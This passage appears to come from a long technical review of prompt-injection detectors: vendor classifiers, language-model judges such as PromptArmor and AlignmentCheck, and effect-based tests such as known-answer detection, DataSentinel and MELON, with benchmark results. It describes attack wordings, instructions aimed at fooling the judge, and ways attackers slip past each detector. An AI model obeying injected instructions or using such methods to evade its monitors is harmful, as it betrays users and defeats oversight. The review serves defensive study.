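If AWS means percentage points, the two figures are consistent. A 30-point rise in TPR adds 15 points to the average, and a 2-point fall in FPR adds 1 more. But AWS doesn't give the starting values. The TPR could have risen from 40% to 70% or from 65% to 95%, and a buyer would view those two detectors very differently.

The better tier, Standard, also requires cross-region inference, so AWS may process a request in a different region from the one where the customer sent it. According to Google's release notes, customers who require their data to stay in the Seoul region can't use its injection filter. Companies with strict rules about data location may have to choose between those rules and the service.

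### Languages and file types

Lakera Guard has the longest list of languages, with more than 100 according to Check Point. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* has 84 entries for the Standard tier, a few of which are the same language in another script. AWS tuned its models for 17 of these and only tested the rest. The Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish, and AWS warns that its guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages.

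The other lists are shorter. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists eight languages in which the company trained and tested its models, and Google has tested its filter in nine. Google's release notes also mention a translation step for non-English requests, which suggests the detector may sometimes score a translation instead of the attacker's own words. These lists don't show how many attacks each detector catches in a given language.

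The claim about file types is strongest for Google. Model Armor can extract and screen the text of PDFs and Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, whereas a small classifier needs separate software for the extraction. Since June 2026, Model Armor has also screened images as a preview feature, but not images embedded in files. It doesn't handle audio or video, or decode text in encodings such as Base64. Bedrock's filter accepts text and images. Check Point's *Introduction to AI Agent Security* lists text as fully supported, with audio in early access and images still to come.

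### Keeping the model secret

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can calculate how each change to a text will move its score. Without them, the attacker has to submit texts and see which ones get through. This takes more time and may attract attention, so keeping the weights secret gives hosted services some protection.

An attacker may be able to open an account with a commercial detection service and experiment there. Lakera Guard can return a confidence level for each detector, which would give the attacker more information than a yes or no. Cloudflare sells its injection scores only as a paid addition to its Enterprise plan, which makes access harder. Check Point also offers a self-hosted version of its detector, which runs on computers it doesn't control. Researchers have already run adaptive attacks against Model Armor.

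Microsoft warns that Prompt Shields may miss attacks and flag legitimate prompts. It doesn't present secrecy or any other feature of the service as sufficient protection, and it tells customers to add other layers of validation, as Microsoft and Google do in their own products.

### Lakera's benchmark and outside tests

Secrecy also makes these products harder to compare. Lakera tries to address this with the Prompt Injection Test (PINT). In *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, the company argues that developers have overfitted their detectors to every public benchmark, so 99% accuracy on one doesn't mean a detector works in practice. Lakera keeps the PINT inputs private to avoid this, and can produce new versions if detectors start to overfit to PINT too.

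PINT contains 3,007 English inputs. The malicious ones come from public injection datasets, Lakera's database of attacks, and known jailbreaks. The benign ones include chat messages, public documents, and "hard negatives", which are worded like injections, as the prompts in NotInject are. The hard negatives make PINT a better test than one that pairs obvious attacks with small talk.

Lakera promises never to train its detector directly on PINT inputs. The detector still has an advantage, because some of the inputs come from Lakera's own database, and the detector has probably trained on similar texts from it. Lakera also decided which texts count as attacks. If it used the narrow definition in its documentation, a rival product that flags any stray instruction in a document would lose points for working as its developer intended.

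An overall score also depends on the mixture of inputs. If hard negatives made up 5% of a test, a detector could flag every one of them and still be right 95% of the time. A test in English can't support a claim about 100 languages. Lakera publishes the code for running the benchmark on other datasets. A company would probably learn more from trying several services on its own emails and documents than from the published scores.

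Check Point suggests several public datasets for buyers who want to run a test, and asks those who want a formal evaluation to contact it. One of the largest datasets it lists under prompt injection is ALERT, an adversarial set of 45,731 prompts. It consists of harmful instructions designed to test content moderation, which is a different task from detecting prompt injection.

Independent researchers have trouble getting access to closed tools. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) identified 13 security tools, nine closed and four open-source, but tested only seven because many vendors of closed tools did not take part. The researchers built a dataset of malicious prompts and compared the tools with ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, a general-purpose model that raised too many false alarms to be useful as a detector.

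Lakera Guard and LLM Guard were the best tools overall. LLM Guard is open-source, so a customer could have used one of the two best tools for free. The result doesn't cover the six tools left out, and the vendors have updated their products since.

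## The case for asking a language model to judge

A classifier that sees only a shared file can't tell whether the setup steps in it are the user's task or an attack. People who favor language models as judges conclude that a detector has to see the user's request and understand it well enough to recognize when a text would lead the agent to do something else. They think only a language model can do that.

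Supporters of this approach can also point to evidence that training on labeled attacks teaches shortcuts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and gave it to chat models fine-tuned to resist injections. One version of Llama 3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%. Without the fine-tuning, it refused the second only 4% of the time. Attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, so the model had apparently learned to reject whatever came second. The study tested protected models, not detectors, but small classifiers learn from similar labeled examples.

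### The suspicious reviewer

A few days after ChatGPT's release, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2022) proposed in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* that a separate language model check each prompt before ChatGPT received it. They told this model to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, "with a strong security mindset". They warned it that hackers had written some of the prompts and asked whether to let the next one through. If it answered no, the user would get an error message.

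The proposal targeted jailbreaks, where the user is the suspected attacker, so the reviewer had no trusted request to compare the prompt with. In a handful of tests, the reviewer rejected a request for a poem about breaking into a house and accepted a question about the time in a city. Armstrong and Gorman expected the approach to improve as language models did, but they gave a 95% chance that someone would break this exact version within a week.

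Readers soon found problems with it. Beth Barnes got the reviewer to approve prompts that imitated its own instructions, including one that then made a GPT model produce violent content. Another reader tried four harmless requests, including one for Beowulf as a television theme song, and the reviewer blocked them all. Robert Miles pointed out that the reviewer gave its verdict before its explanation, so the reasoning couldn't affect the verdict. Armstrong agreed that it was better to put the explanation first.

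### Adding the user's request

In an indirect injection the user isn't the suspect, so a judge can measure the text against the user's request. Liu gave a model the request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score comes from the first token of the reply:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.75. The remaining 0.6, spread over other words, doesn't count. Two small judges that Liu built this way caught 54% to 78% of injections in agents' tool outputs at a 1% FPR. But a judge scored this way can't reason before it answers, which was Miles's complaint about the 2022 reviewer. (AlignSentinel also separates instructions that fit the user's task from those that don't, but it uses a model's attention instead of asking a question.)

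A threshold chosen on one kind of text may work badly on another. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set a judge's threshold on benign examples from direct-injection data, then tested the judge on indirect attacks that try to hijack the model. The judge missed 80.5% of them. It still ranked attacks above benign texts, but its scores covered a narrower range, so most attacks fell below the old threshold. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a language model judge had the highest AUROC on a mixture of benchmarks, yet no method in the comparison caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

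### Four designs

Later systems differ in what they show the judge and what they do with its verdict.

| System | What the judge receives | Training | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | The agent's input, including the user's task and the tool output | None | Software deletes the injected text and the agent continues |
| CourtGuard | The suspect text alone | None | Left to the application |
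| AlignmentCheck | The user's goal, the agent's earlier steps and its latest action | None, but the prompt contains worked examples | The run stops |
| WebAgentGuard | The user's instruction, a screenshot and the page's text | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | The user approves the action or the run ends |

### Judging the text

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ask an ordinary commercial model to check the agent's input for an injected prompt and copy out any it finds. Models often change spaces or punctuation when they copy, so the software searches the original for the same words in the same order, with any characters between them, and deletes the match. The agent continues with the cleaned text, so a correct alarm doesn't stop the user's task.

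The test used AgentDojo with four attack wordings and a GPT-4.1 agent. The error rates and task completion are averages over the four. The attack success rate (ASR) is stricter, since an attacker's goal counts as achieved if any of the four wordings worked.

| Guard | FPR | FNR | User tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
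| PromptArmor, GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.0% | 0% |
| PromptArmor, o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

With the three stronger models, the agent completed more tasks than it did with no guard, because the injections no longer diverted it from them. Each tool output requires at least one extra call to a large model.

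These are the best figures for any judge here, but the test was fairly easy. All four attack wordings are conspicuous, for instance posing as a system message or an important notice, so a model could catch them without comparing them with the user's task. The models may also have seen AgentDojo in training. Shi and colleagues ran a memorization test on GPT-4.1 and think this is unlikely. They add that GPT-3.5, which predates the benchmark, was still effective. But it made far more errors than the newer models, so its result is weak evidence about how they got error rates so close to zero.

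How well the judge works depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Shi and colleagues found that naive prompts didn't work. Among open Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones generally did better, and letting the model reason first helped mid-sized ones most.

Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, tried to improve the judgments of models small enough for a company to run on its own computers. One copy of the model argues that a text is benign, another argues that it is an injection, and a third reads both arguments and decides. They compared this method with a single judge on 5,000 attacks from the LLMail-Inject email contest and 330 benign prompts from NotInject.

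| Model | Attacks caught, one judge | Attacks caught, CourtGuard | Benign flagged, one judge | Benign flagged, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Wu and Maslowski suggest that CourtGuard raises fewer false alarms because its judge has to consider the innocent reading, whereas a single judge often assumes an answer in its opening sentence. That may be true, but with Gemma and Llama the debate also caused CourtGuard to miss many real attacks, and a higher threshold would have had much the same effect without two extra model calls. The two advocates run in parallel, but inference can still take several seconds on a local machine. CourtGuard also isn't given the user's task, so its results don't show whether knowing the task helps.

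### Judging the agent's behavior

Meta's AlignmentCheck looks for the injection's effect on the agent. After each action, a language model receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the latest action with the agent's stated reason for it. The model writes an observation, then its reasoning, then a verdict, in the order Miles recommended. The prompt instructs it to give the agent the benefit of the doubt and flag only actions that clearly have nothing to do with the goal.

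In one recorded run, the user asked an agent to look at two people's websites and message each of them with feedback. The agent opened the first site, and the judge passed the action after 0.86 seconds. The agent then opened a third site that the user hadn't mentioned, and the judge flagged it after 1.49 seconds. The lenient prompt probably makes it harder to catch attacks that stay close to the user's task, such as a changed account number on a payment the user requested.

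Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on 600 scenarios in a simulated smartphone, half of them with attacks. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it detected over 83% of the attacks with an FPR of 2.5%. On the recorded AgentDojo runs, it reduced the ASR from 17.6% to 2.9%, compared with 7.5% for Prompt Guard 2. Task completion fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, a much larger loss than Prompt Guard 2 caused. Using both detectors gave an ASR of 1.75% and task completion of 42.7%. Because the runs were recorded, some alarms counted as prevention might have come too late to stop the harmful action in a live agent.

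Smaller judges did worse. Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters also blocked attacks on AgentDojo, but they stopped so many legitimate runs that task completion fell sharply. When an agent shopping for Halloween items switched to looking up saved apartments, all six Llama models gave the right verdict, but the smallest justified it by criticizing the agent's product search, which was part of the user's task.

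A large model that runs after every action adds delay and expense, so Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend full checks for agents that handle sensitive data or perform critical actions. They are also exploring checks that run only at risky moments and smaller models trained to copy the large one.

### Training a judge

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, trained a smaller judge to remove the delay. Their guard comes in two versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and reads images as well as text because an injection on a web page may appear in the screenshot the agent sees. It examines each page while the agent decides what to do next, and the agent's action goes ahead only if the guard approves the page or the user overrides an alarm. The two versions took 2.15 and 3.24 seconds per step, while the agents took between 5.4 and 7.7, so the agent never had to wait, though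 the operator still pays to run a second model.

GPT-5 generated the training pages, covering 164 topics and 230 design styles, and the researchers inserted instructions at random positions in some of them. The guard first learned from 1,921 examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning on another 3,454 examples followed. For each example, the guard wrote five answers, and each answer earned a reward *r* of 1 if it had the required format and the right verdict, and 0 otherwise. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

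A = (r − mean of the five rewards) / standard deviation of the five rewards

A correct answer is reinforced most when the other four are wrong. If all five are wrong, none is favored over the others, so the guard learns nothing from the example. This happened when the researchers trained the larger model without the first stage. The model rarely produced the required format, so it earned no rewards, and its accuracy stayed at 53.2%. With both stages, its accuracy reached 99.2%.

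On 1,000 held-out pages made the same way, the larger guard caught 98.4% of the injections without a false alarm. GPT-4.1 also raised no false alarms but caught only 49.8%. The inserted instructions came from a public collection of chatbot tasks. Many were harmless, and GPT-4.1 may not have classified those as attacks.

Pages from other sources are a better test. On popular websites to which the researchers had added deceptive pop-ups, the larger guard caught 90.2% of the attacks and GPT-4.1 caught 80.1%. Chen and colleagues report that 91.3% of the guard's alarms were correct. Together with its accuracy, this implies a false positive rate of about 8%. GPT-4.1 still had no false positives. On two datasets that contain only attacks, the guard caught 87.6% and 93.7%.

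In live tests on imitations of Amazon, Booking and the BBC, the larger guard cut the attack success rate against a browser agent running on Gemini 2.0 Pro from 84–97% to zero. It also somewhat lowered the agents' success rate on tasks without attacks, most of all on shopping sites, where tasks take more steps. Chen and colleagues recovered part of this loss by letting a simulated user dismiss a false alarm once and continue the run, though real users may sometimes misjudge the page.

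### Can an attacker instruct the judge?

The main objection to all these systems is that a judge is a language model and may follow instructions in the text it examines. Barnes showed this with the 2022 reviewer. Comparing the text with the user's request doesn't remove the problem, because the text can include instructions for the judge too.

One reply is that a judge needs no tools and can have a very narrow output. A hijacked judge that can only answer yes or no can't send an email or pay an invoice. PromptArmor's guard writes more than yes or no, but the software uses its output only to delete words, so a hijacked guard could damage a document but not add an instruction to it. These restrictions limit the harm a judge can do directly, but they don't help if the attacker only wants the judge to let the text through.

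Supporters also argue that a model can recognize an injection that it would otherwise obey. In tests by Shi and colleagues, attacks hijacked an undefended GPT-4.1 agent in 54.5% of cases, but GPT-4.1 missed only 0.13% of contaminated texts when asked to look for injections. AgentDojo's standard attacks target the agent, not the guard, so this comparison alone doesn't answer the objection. Shi and colleagues also report that PromptArmor withstood attacks designed to get around it. Wu and Maslowski chose models they considered powerful enough to avoid being injected, but tested only fixed attacks from public datasets.

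AlignmentCheck leaves tool outputs out of the judge's input to keep the attacker's text away from it. Some of that text can still reach the judge, because an agent may repeat in its reasoning what it has read. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection could manipulate both the agent and the judge, and suggest scanning the judge's input with Prompt Guard first.

There is some evidence for combining a language model judge with a small classifier. *Confidently Wrong* tested the attacks with an added instruction aimed at the judge. The judge then missed more of them, while two small classifiers missed fewer. The added instruction probably gives a classifier more attack-like text to detect. An attacker facing both would have to influence the judge without triggering the classifier.

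Fine-tuning may make a judge respond more like a classifier. Chen and colleagues added a sentence to malicious pages telling WebAgentGuard to return a negative verdict, and detection rose in seven of eight comparisons. They conclude that the sentence's position makes no difference, but in the eighth comparison, with the sentence at the end of the page, the larger guard's detection fell from 93.7% to 90.2%. They tried only one wording, which was blunt, and a judge that has learned to react to blunt wording could still miss a subtler instruction. It may also pick up some of the shortcuts that Li and colleagues found in other fine-tuned models.

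## The case for testing what the text does to a model

Small classifiers and language model judges both estimate whether a text contains an injection. Other researchers prefer to test the text by having a model read it while working on a task and checking whether it diverts the model. If it does, the text contains an instruction that a model will follow, whatever its wording.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attacker's task can be legitimate in itself, so the text may not look suspicious. But an injection that works has to change what some model does. A test for that change doesn't depend on a list of suspicious phrases, and in its simplest form it needs no training on labeled attacks.

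### Known-answer detection

The simplest test gives a model a task whose answer only the detector knows. Liu and colleagues credit the idea to Yohei Nakajima, who described it on Twitter in 2022. The detector picks a random secret key *k*, such as DGDSGNH, and writes a detection instruction *s_d* that tells a model to repeat the key once while ignoring the text that follows. It then adds the suspect text *x* and sends both to a detection model *g*, which need not be the protected model. The rule is:

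*x* is contaminated if *k* ∉ *g*(*s_d* ⊕ *x*), and clean otherwise

The detector raises an alarm whenever the key is missing from the reply. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a sentence from a film review that praises a story about two misfits. The detection model reads the detector's instruction and the sentence, then replies with the key, "DGDSGNH", so the detector classifies the text as clean. In the second case, the same sentence is followed by an instruction to classify the sentiment of another, much more critical review. The model does the attacker's task instead of the detector's and replies "negative". Because the key is missing, the detector classifies the text as contaminated.

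The added instruction doesn't mention any earlier instructions, so a classifier limited to explicit overrides, such as Prompt Guard 2, should let it through.

The key has to be random so that an attacker can't write it into the text in advance. Seven letters allow about 8 billion keys, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess the right one. Even with a random key, the model may fail to repeat it after reading a clean text, which causes a false alarm, or it may ignore an injected instruction and repeat the key, which lets the attack through.

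### The 2023 benchmark

Liu and colleagues compared known-answer detection with four other methods in their 2023 benchmark. They used their strongest attack, which combines special characters, a false claim that the user's task is complete, and a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. They used GPT-4 for every method except the two based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. For those they used a Llama 2 model, because GPT-4 doesn't provide the necessary probabilities. The table gives the average over seven user tasks, with the lowest and highest task results in brackets.

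| Method | What it checks | Attacks missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the whole text looks | 94% (77–100%) | 2% (0–3%) |
| Windowed perplexity | How improbable each stretch of the text looks | 80% (40–99%) | 2% (0–4%) |
| Response-based | Whether the protected model's reply is a valid answer to the user's task | 40% (15–100%) | 3% (0–13%) |
| Asking a model | Whether the model would allow the text through | 0% | 41% (15–93%) |
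| Known-answer | Whether the model still repeats the key | 4% (0–12%) | 1% (0–7%) |

The perplexity filters failed because injected instructions are usually fluent English. Asking GPT-4 directly, with a prompt based on Armstrong and Gorman's 2022 reviewer, caught every attack but also rejected 93% of the clean texts in the hate speech task and 83% in the spam task. GPT-4 may have been judging the content of those texts rather than whether they contained an injection.

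Response-based detection also tests the effect of a text, but on the protected model's real task. If a spam filter replies with anything other than "spam" or "not spam", something has diverted it. The method worked for the five classification tasks, missing 15% to 17% of attacks. One in seven of those attacks used the same type of task as the user's, so its answer would look valid. These attacks probably account for nearly all the misses. For summarization and grammar correction, where almost any text could be a valid reply, the method missed every attack.

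Known-answer detection was clearly the best of the five, but it did worse against simpler attacks. With sentiment analysis as the attacker's task, it missed none of the attacks that relied on special characters. It missed 14% of plain injected instructions, 19% of those that followed a false claim of completion, and 31% of those that followed an override phrase. When the user's task was grammar correction, the miss rate for false claims of completion reached 86%.

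Many of the texts the detector missed then worked on the protected model. So GPT-4 could obey an instruction while correcting grammar even though it had resisted the same instruction while repeating a key. Whether a text diverts a model from its task depends partly on the task, and the detector tests only one, repeating a key.

### DataSentinel

Four of the five researchers behind the benchmark, together with Dawn Song, tried to fix this with DataSentinel, which trains the detection model to be *more* vulnerable to injection. Developers normally want a model to ignore instructions in data, but known-answer detection raises an alarm only if the injected instruction overrides the detector's own. A more vulnerable model is therefore better at detecting injections. Following an injected instruction can do little damage, because the detector only searches the model's reply for the key.

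Liu and colleagues tested the opposite kind of model, using StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a model to disregard instructions in its data. When used for known-answer detection, a StruQ model missed 99% of the texts from an attack optimized against it, and a SecAlign model missed 95%. Although the models had ignored the attacker during detection, 5% of the missed texts still got the StruQ model to carry out the attacker's task when it was also used for the user's task, and 4% did so with SecAlign. Both models also became worse at the user's task.

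A detector trained on a fixed set of attacks may fail on new ones. DataSentinel therefore simulates an attacker who adapts to the detection model as it learns. The simulated attacker knows everything about the system, including the key, which a real attacker wouldn't know.

#### The attacker's objective

Both sides of the game use the same cross-entropy loss as small classifiers, summed over the tokens of the key and written ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s_d* ⊕ *x*)). For a key of four tokens, the loss is about 0.4 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, and about 9.2 if it gives each a probability of 0.1. A low loss means the model is likely to repeat the key, so the detector will probably call the text clean.

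The attacker wants an altered text *x̃* that passes the detector and also works on the protected model *f*. If *s* is the user's instruction and *y* is the reply the attacker wants, the attacker's problem is:

max over *x̃* of [ −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s_d* ⊕ *x̃*)) − α · ℓ(*y*, *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*)) ]

The first term is highest when the detection model repeats the key. The second is highest when the protected model gives the reply the attacker wants. The constant α sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Without the second term, the attacker could score well by submitting a clean text that does nothing.

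#### The defender's objective

The defender adjusts the weights of *g*, using a set of altered texts *x̃* and a set of clean texts *x*:

min over *g* of [ −mean ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s_d* ⊕ *x̃*)) + β · mean ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s_d* ⊕ *x*)) ]

The first term rewards the model for failing to repeat the key after an injected text, which lowers the false-negative rate. The second rewards it for repeating the key after a clean text, which lowers the false-positive rate, and β sets the balance between them. The defender needs both terms because a model trained with only the first could learn never to repeat the key and would flag everything, while a model trained with only the second could learn always to repeat it and would flag nothing.

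The attacker's first term and the defender's first term are the same quantity. One side tries to raise it and the other to lower it, so the two problems combine into a single minimax problem:

min over *g* of { mean over task pairs of max over *x̃* of [ −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s_d* ⊕ *x̃*)) − α · ℓ(*y*, *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*)) ] + β · mean ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s_d* ⊕ *x*)) }

The inner maximization finds the best attack on the current detection model. The outer minimization finds the detection model that does best when the attacker always uses the best attack against it. The term for the protected model affects which attacks the defender faces, but it doesn't contain *g*, so the defender can't change it by adjusting *g*.

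#### The training loop

Nobody can solve this problem exactly, because the attacker would have to search through all possible texts for every pair of user's task and attacker's task. DataSentinel approximates a solution by alternating between the two sides. Training starts from Mistral 7B, a small open model, and 500 short summarization tasks. Each round has three steps:

1. The program picks one of the 500 tasks at random as the attacker's and treats the others as users' tasks.
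2. It holds the detection model fixed and improves the attack. To save computation, it optimizes only one short string, which it places between the user's data and the attacker's task in every pair.
3. It holds the attack fixed and updates the detection model for 500 steps, each on a small mixture of injected and clean texts.

Training beyond three rounds brought little improvement. The whole process took about three hours on one graphics card, which would cost $0.90 to rent. Each check took 1.6 seconds, while the protected model took 15.3 seconds to do its task. A version with 1 billion parameters took 0.7 seconds per check and was about as accurate.

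### What DataSentinel caught and missed

The test used seven kinds of user task and nine existing attacks. Seven of the attacks can carry any task, so Liu and colleagues combined each of them with all 49 pairings of user's and attacker's task and made 100 texts per combination. The other two attacks have fixed goals, which are to make the application refuse to work and to make it reveal its instructions. Each produced 700 texts, bringing the total to 35,700 contaminated texts. DataSentinel's false-positive rate was 1% for one user task and zero for the other six. Its false-negative rate was zero in most cases and never above 7%.

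The next table compares it with other detectors. The false-negative rates are for NeuralExec, an attack that optimizes the strings around the injected instruction. The ranges cover the seven tasks.

| Detector | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Known-answer detection without fine-tuning | 1–10% | 0–21% |
| Classifier trained against a simulated attacker | 30–72% | 13–57% |
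| Mistral 7B asked for a yes or no | 89–100% | 8–100% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 60–100% | 0% |

The third row is the most informative because that detector started from the same model and was trained through the same game, but learned to output a label instead of failing to repeat a key. It did much worse on tasks it hadn't seen in training, which suggests that the key test carries over well to new kinds of text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to classifiers, though, since a serious one would train on far more than a few hundred summarization examples. The test was also harsher on Prompt Guard 1 than its row suggests, because it counted the model's broad "injection" label, which Meta later dropped.

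The clean texts were an easy test of false alarms. There were only 700, drawn from sources such as text messages, film reviews and news sentences, which rarely contain instructions, whereas tool outputs often do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag benign instructions in data, and suggest giving it more context, such as the chat history. Like small classifiers, the detection model currently never sees the user's request. If a file contains setup steps that the user wants followed, the model will probably start following them and omit the key, causing a false alarm.

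The method is also limited when the attacker's task is of the same type as the user's. Suppose an application classifies the sentiment of reviews, and the attacker wants a bad review to count as good. The application will already classify the text, so the attacker doesn't need an instruction and can just alter the review until the model gets it wrong. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples and have struggled for years to detect them. Because the altered review contains no instruction to follow, the detection model repeats the key.

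In a test with an attack optimized against the detector, DataSentinel missed 87% of injected texts when the user's task and the injected task were both sentiment analysis. For the other six user tasks it missed at most 6%, compared with 18% to 53% for known-answer detection without fine-tuning. A version of DataSentinel trained without the simulated attacker missed 16% to 43%, so training against that attacker helped. This weakness with tasks of the same type appears only if the attacker leaves out the instruction, and DataSentinel caught ordinary injections even when the types matched.

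### MELON

Known-answer detection tests a text on an artificial task. MELON, developed by Zhu and colleagues, looks at the action that the agent is about to take in its real task. The name stands for "masked re-execution and tool comparison". The idea is that an agent's next action normally depends on what its user asked for. After a successful injection, it depends mainly on the tool output:

P(next action | user's request, earlier actions, tool outputs) ≈ P(next action | tool outputs)

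If so, removing the user's request should make little difference to a hijacked agent and a large difference to a normal one. MELON checks this before each action:

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual, but MELON doesn't let them run yet.
2. The same model runs again on the tool outputs received so far. In place of the user's request, it gets a neutral prompt to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it.
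3. MELON stores every tool call that this masked run proposes, at this step and all earlier ones.
4. It compares the agent's proposed calls with the stored ones. If any two are similar enough, it stops the agent.

For the comparison, MELON turns each call into a short description and uses an embedding model φ to turn the description into a vector. The similarity of two calls *c* and *h* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

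sim(*c*, *h*) = φ(*c*) · φ(*h*) / (|φ(*c*)| |φ(*h*)|)

The default threshold is 0.8. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, because the two runs might word the same message differently.

Suppose a user asks when the next meeting is, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to send the agenda to an outside address. If the agent follows the instruction, the original and masked runs both propose an email to that address, and MELON stops it. If the agent ignores the instruction, the masked run still proposes the email, but no call in the original run matches it, and the user gets an answer. MELON therefore interferes only when the attack is about to work, while classifiers and judges that scan tool outputs would have to stop the agent in both cases, or find and remove the injected text.

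The stored calls from earlier steps matter because the two runs can reach the attacker's task at different times. A hijacked agent may finish part of the user's task first, while the masked run has no other task and starts on the attacker's immediately. Limiting the comparison to tool calls matters even more. When Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's full responses, including the accompanying text, the attack success rate in one test rose from about 1% to 17%.

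#### Results on AgentDojo

The main test used AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with four attack wordings and three models. The attack figures are averages over the four wordings.

| Agent's model | Defense | ASR | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 16.1% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 0.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | None | 15.8% | 46.5% | 57.7% |
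| o3-mini | MELON | 1.0% | 36.3% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 28.5% | 54.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON | 1.3% | 46.3% | 63.9% |

With Protect AI's classifier, attacks on the GPT-4o agent succeeded more often, 2.6% of the time, and the agent completed only 21% of tasks under attack. It did about as badly on tasks with a simple GPT-4o judge, because both detectors end the run as soon as they find an injection. Using MELON and also repeating the user's request after every tool output raised the agent's completion rate under attack to 68.7%, almost the same as with no defense.

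The averages understate how hard the worst case was, because three of the four attack wordings rarely worked on GPT-4o even without a defense. The fourth, which presents the attacker's request as an important message, worked 51% of the time. MELON cut that to 1%, but task completion under this attack fell from 54% to 33%.

MELON's false-positive rate with GPT-4o was 9.3%, or nine of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that in all nine, the user had told the agent to act on outside instructions, such as by paying a bill stored in a file or doing everything on an online to-do list. They argue that these are real security risks because nobody had verified the instructions. That is a reasonable warning, but the user did ask for the bill to be paid, and an assistant that refuses has failed. MELON's design causes these false alarms because the agent also finds the payment instruction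 and proposes the transfer during the masked run, so an authorized instruction produces a match just as a planted one does.

#### The second run and the attacks it misses

The model runs twice at every step, so API costs roughly double. Latency rises much less, because the two runs can happen in parallel and the main addition is the time to compute the embeddings. Known-answer detection is cheaper because it can use a small separate model and needs only a short reply.

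MELON compares only tool calls. In an analysis of 66 attacks that got through, 73% achieved their goal through the text of the agent's reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. The caterer's limerick would get through the same way. In another 15%, the masked run called a tool to fetch information the agent already had from an earlier step, so the calls didn't match. The rest involved agents that made up information or called tools that didn't exist.

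Zhu and colleagues call MELON a provable defense on the basis of an extended version that uses *n* different neutral prompts and averages the similarity over all the masked runs. If the average similarity for a benign action is expected to be μ, and the threshold θ is higher than μ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm:

P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the limit is about 0.03%. A matching formula limits the chance of missing an attack whose expected similarity is above the threshold. But an attack that works through the agent's reply produces no matching tool calls under any neutral prompt, so its expected similarity is below the threshold and extra runs make a miss more certain. A hundred masked runs per step would also take far too much computation for most applications.

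### Repeating the key is only a proxy

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) object to the logic of known-answer detection in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*. The detector can't directly observe whether the model followed an injected instruction, so it checks whether the model repeated the key. The method assumes that a model which outputs the key must have followed the detection instruction and ignored everything else.

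That assumption is false, because a model can follow the attacker's instruction and still output the key. Keeping the key secret from the attacker isn't enough, since the detection model reads the key and the suspect text in the same prompt. The key's presence in the reply doesn't show why the model produced it. This objection differs from an ordinary complaint about accuracy because the detection model may behave exactly as its designers intended, by following the injected instruction, and the detector will still classify the text as clean.

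Choudhary and colleagues express this as a sum of two probabilities:

FNR = ε₁ + ε₂ · I

Here ε₁ is the chance that the model follows the detection instruction despite the injection, and ε₂ is the chance that it follows the injected instruction. I is 1 if following the injected instruction also produces the key, and 0 otherwise. For ordinary attacks I is 0, because an attacker who wants a sentiment label or a malicious link has no reason to produce a random string. The false-negative rate is then ε₁, which DataSentinel's training reduces. For an attacker who exploits the gap, I is 1, and the rate becomes ε₁ + ε₂.

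DataSentinel lowers ε₁ by making the model more likely to follow injected instructions, which raises ε₂. If a model always followed one instruction or the other, ε₁ and ε₂ would add up to 1, and every attack of this kind would get through no matter how the defender balanced the two. Real models sometimes follow neither, so the actual success rate is lower, but an attack based on this idea still got past DataSentinel most of the time.

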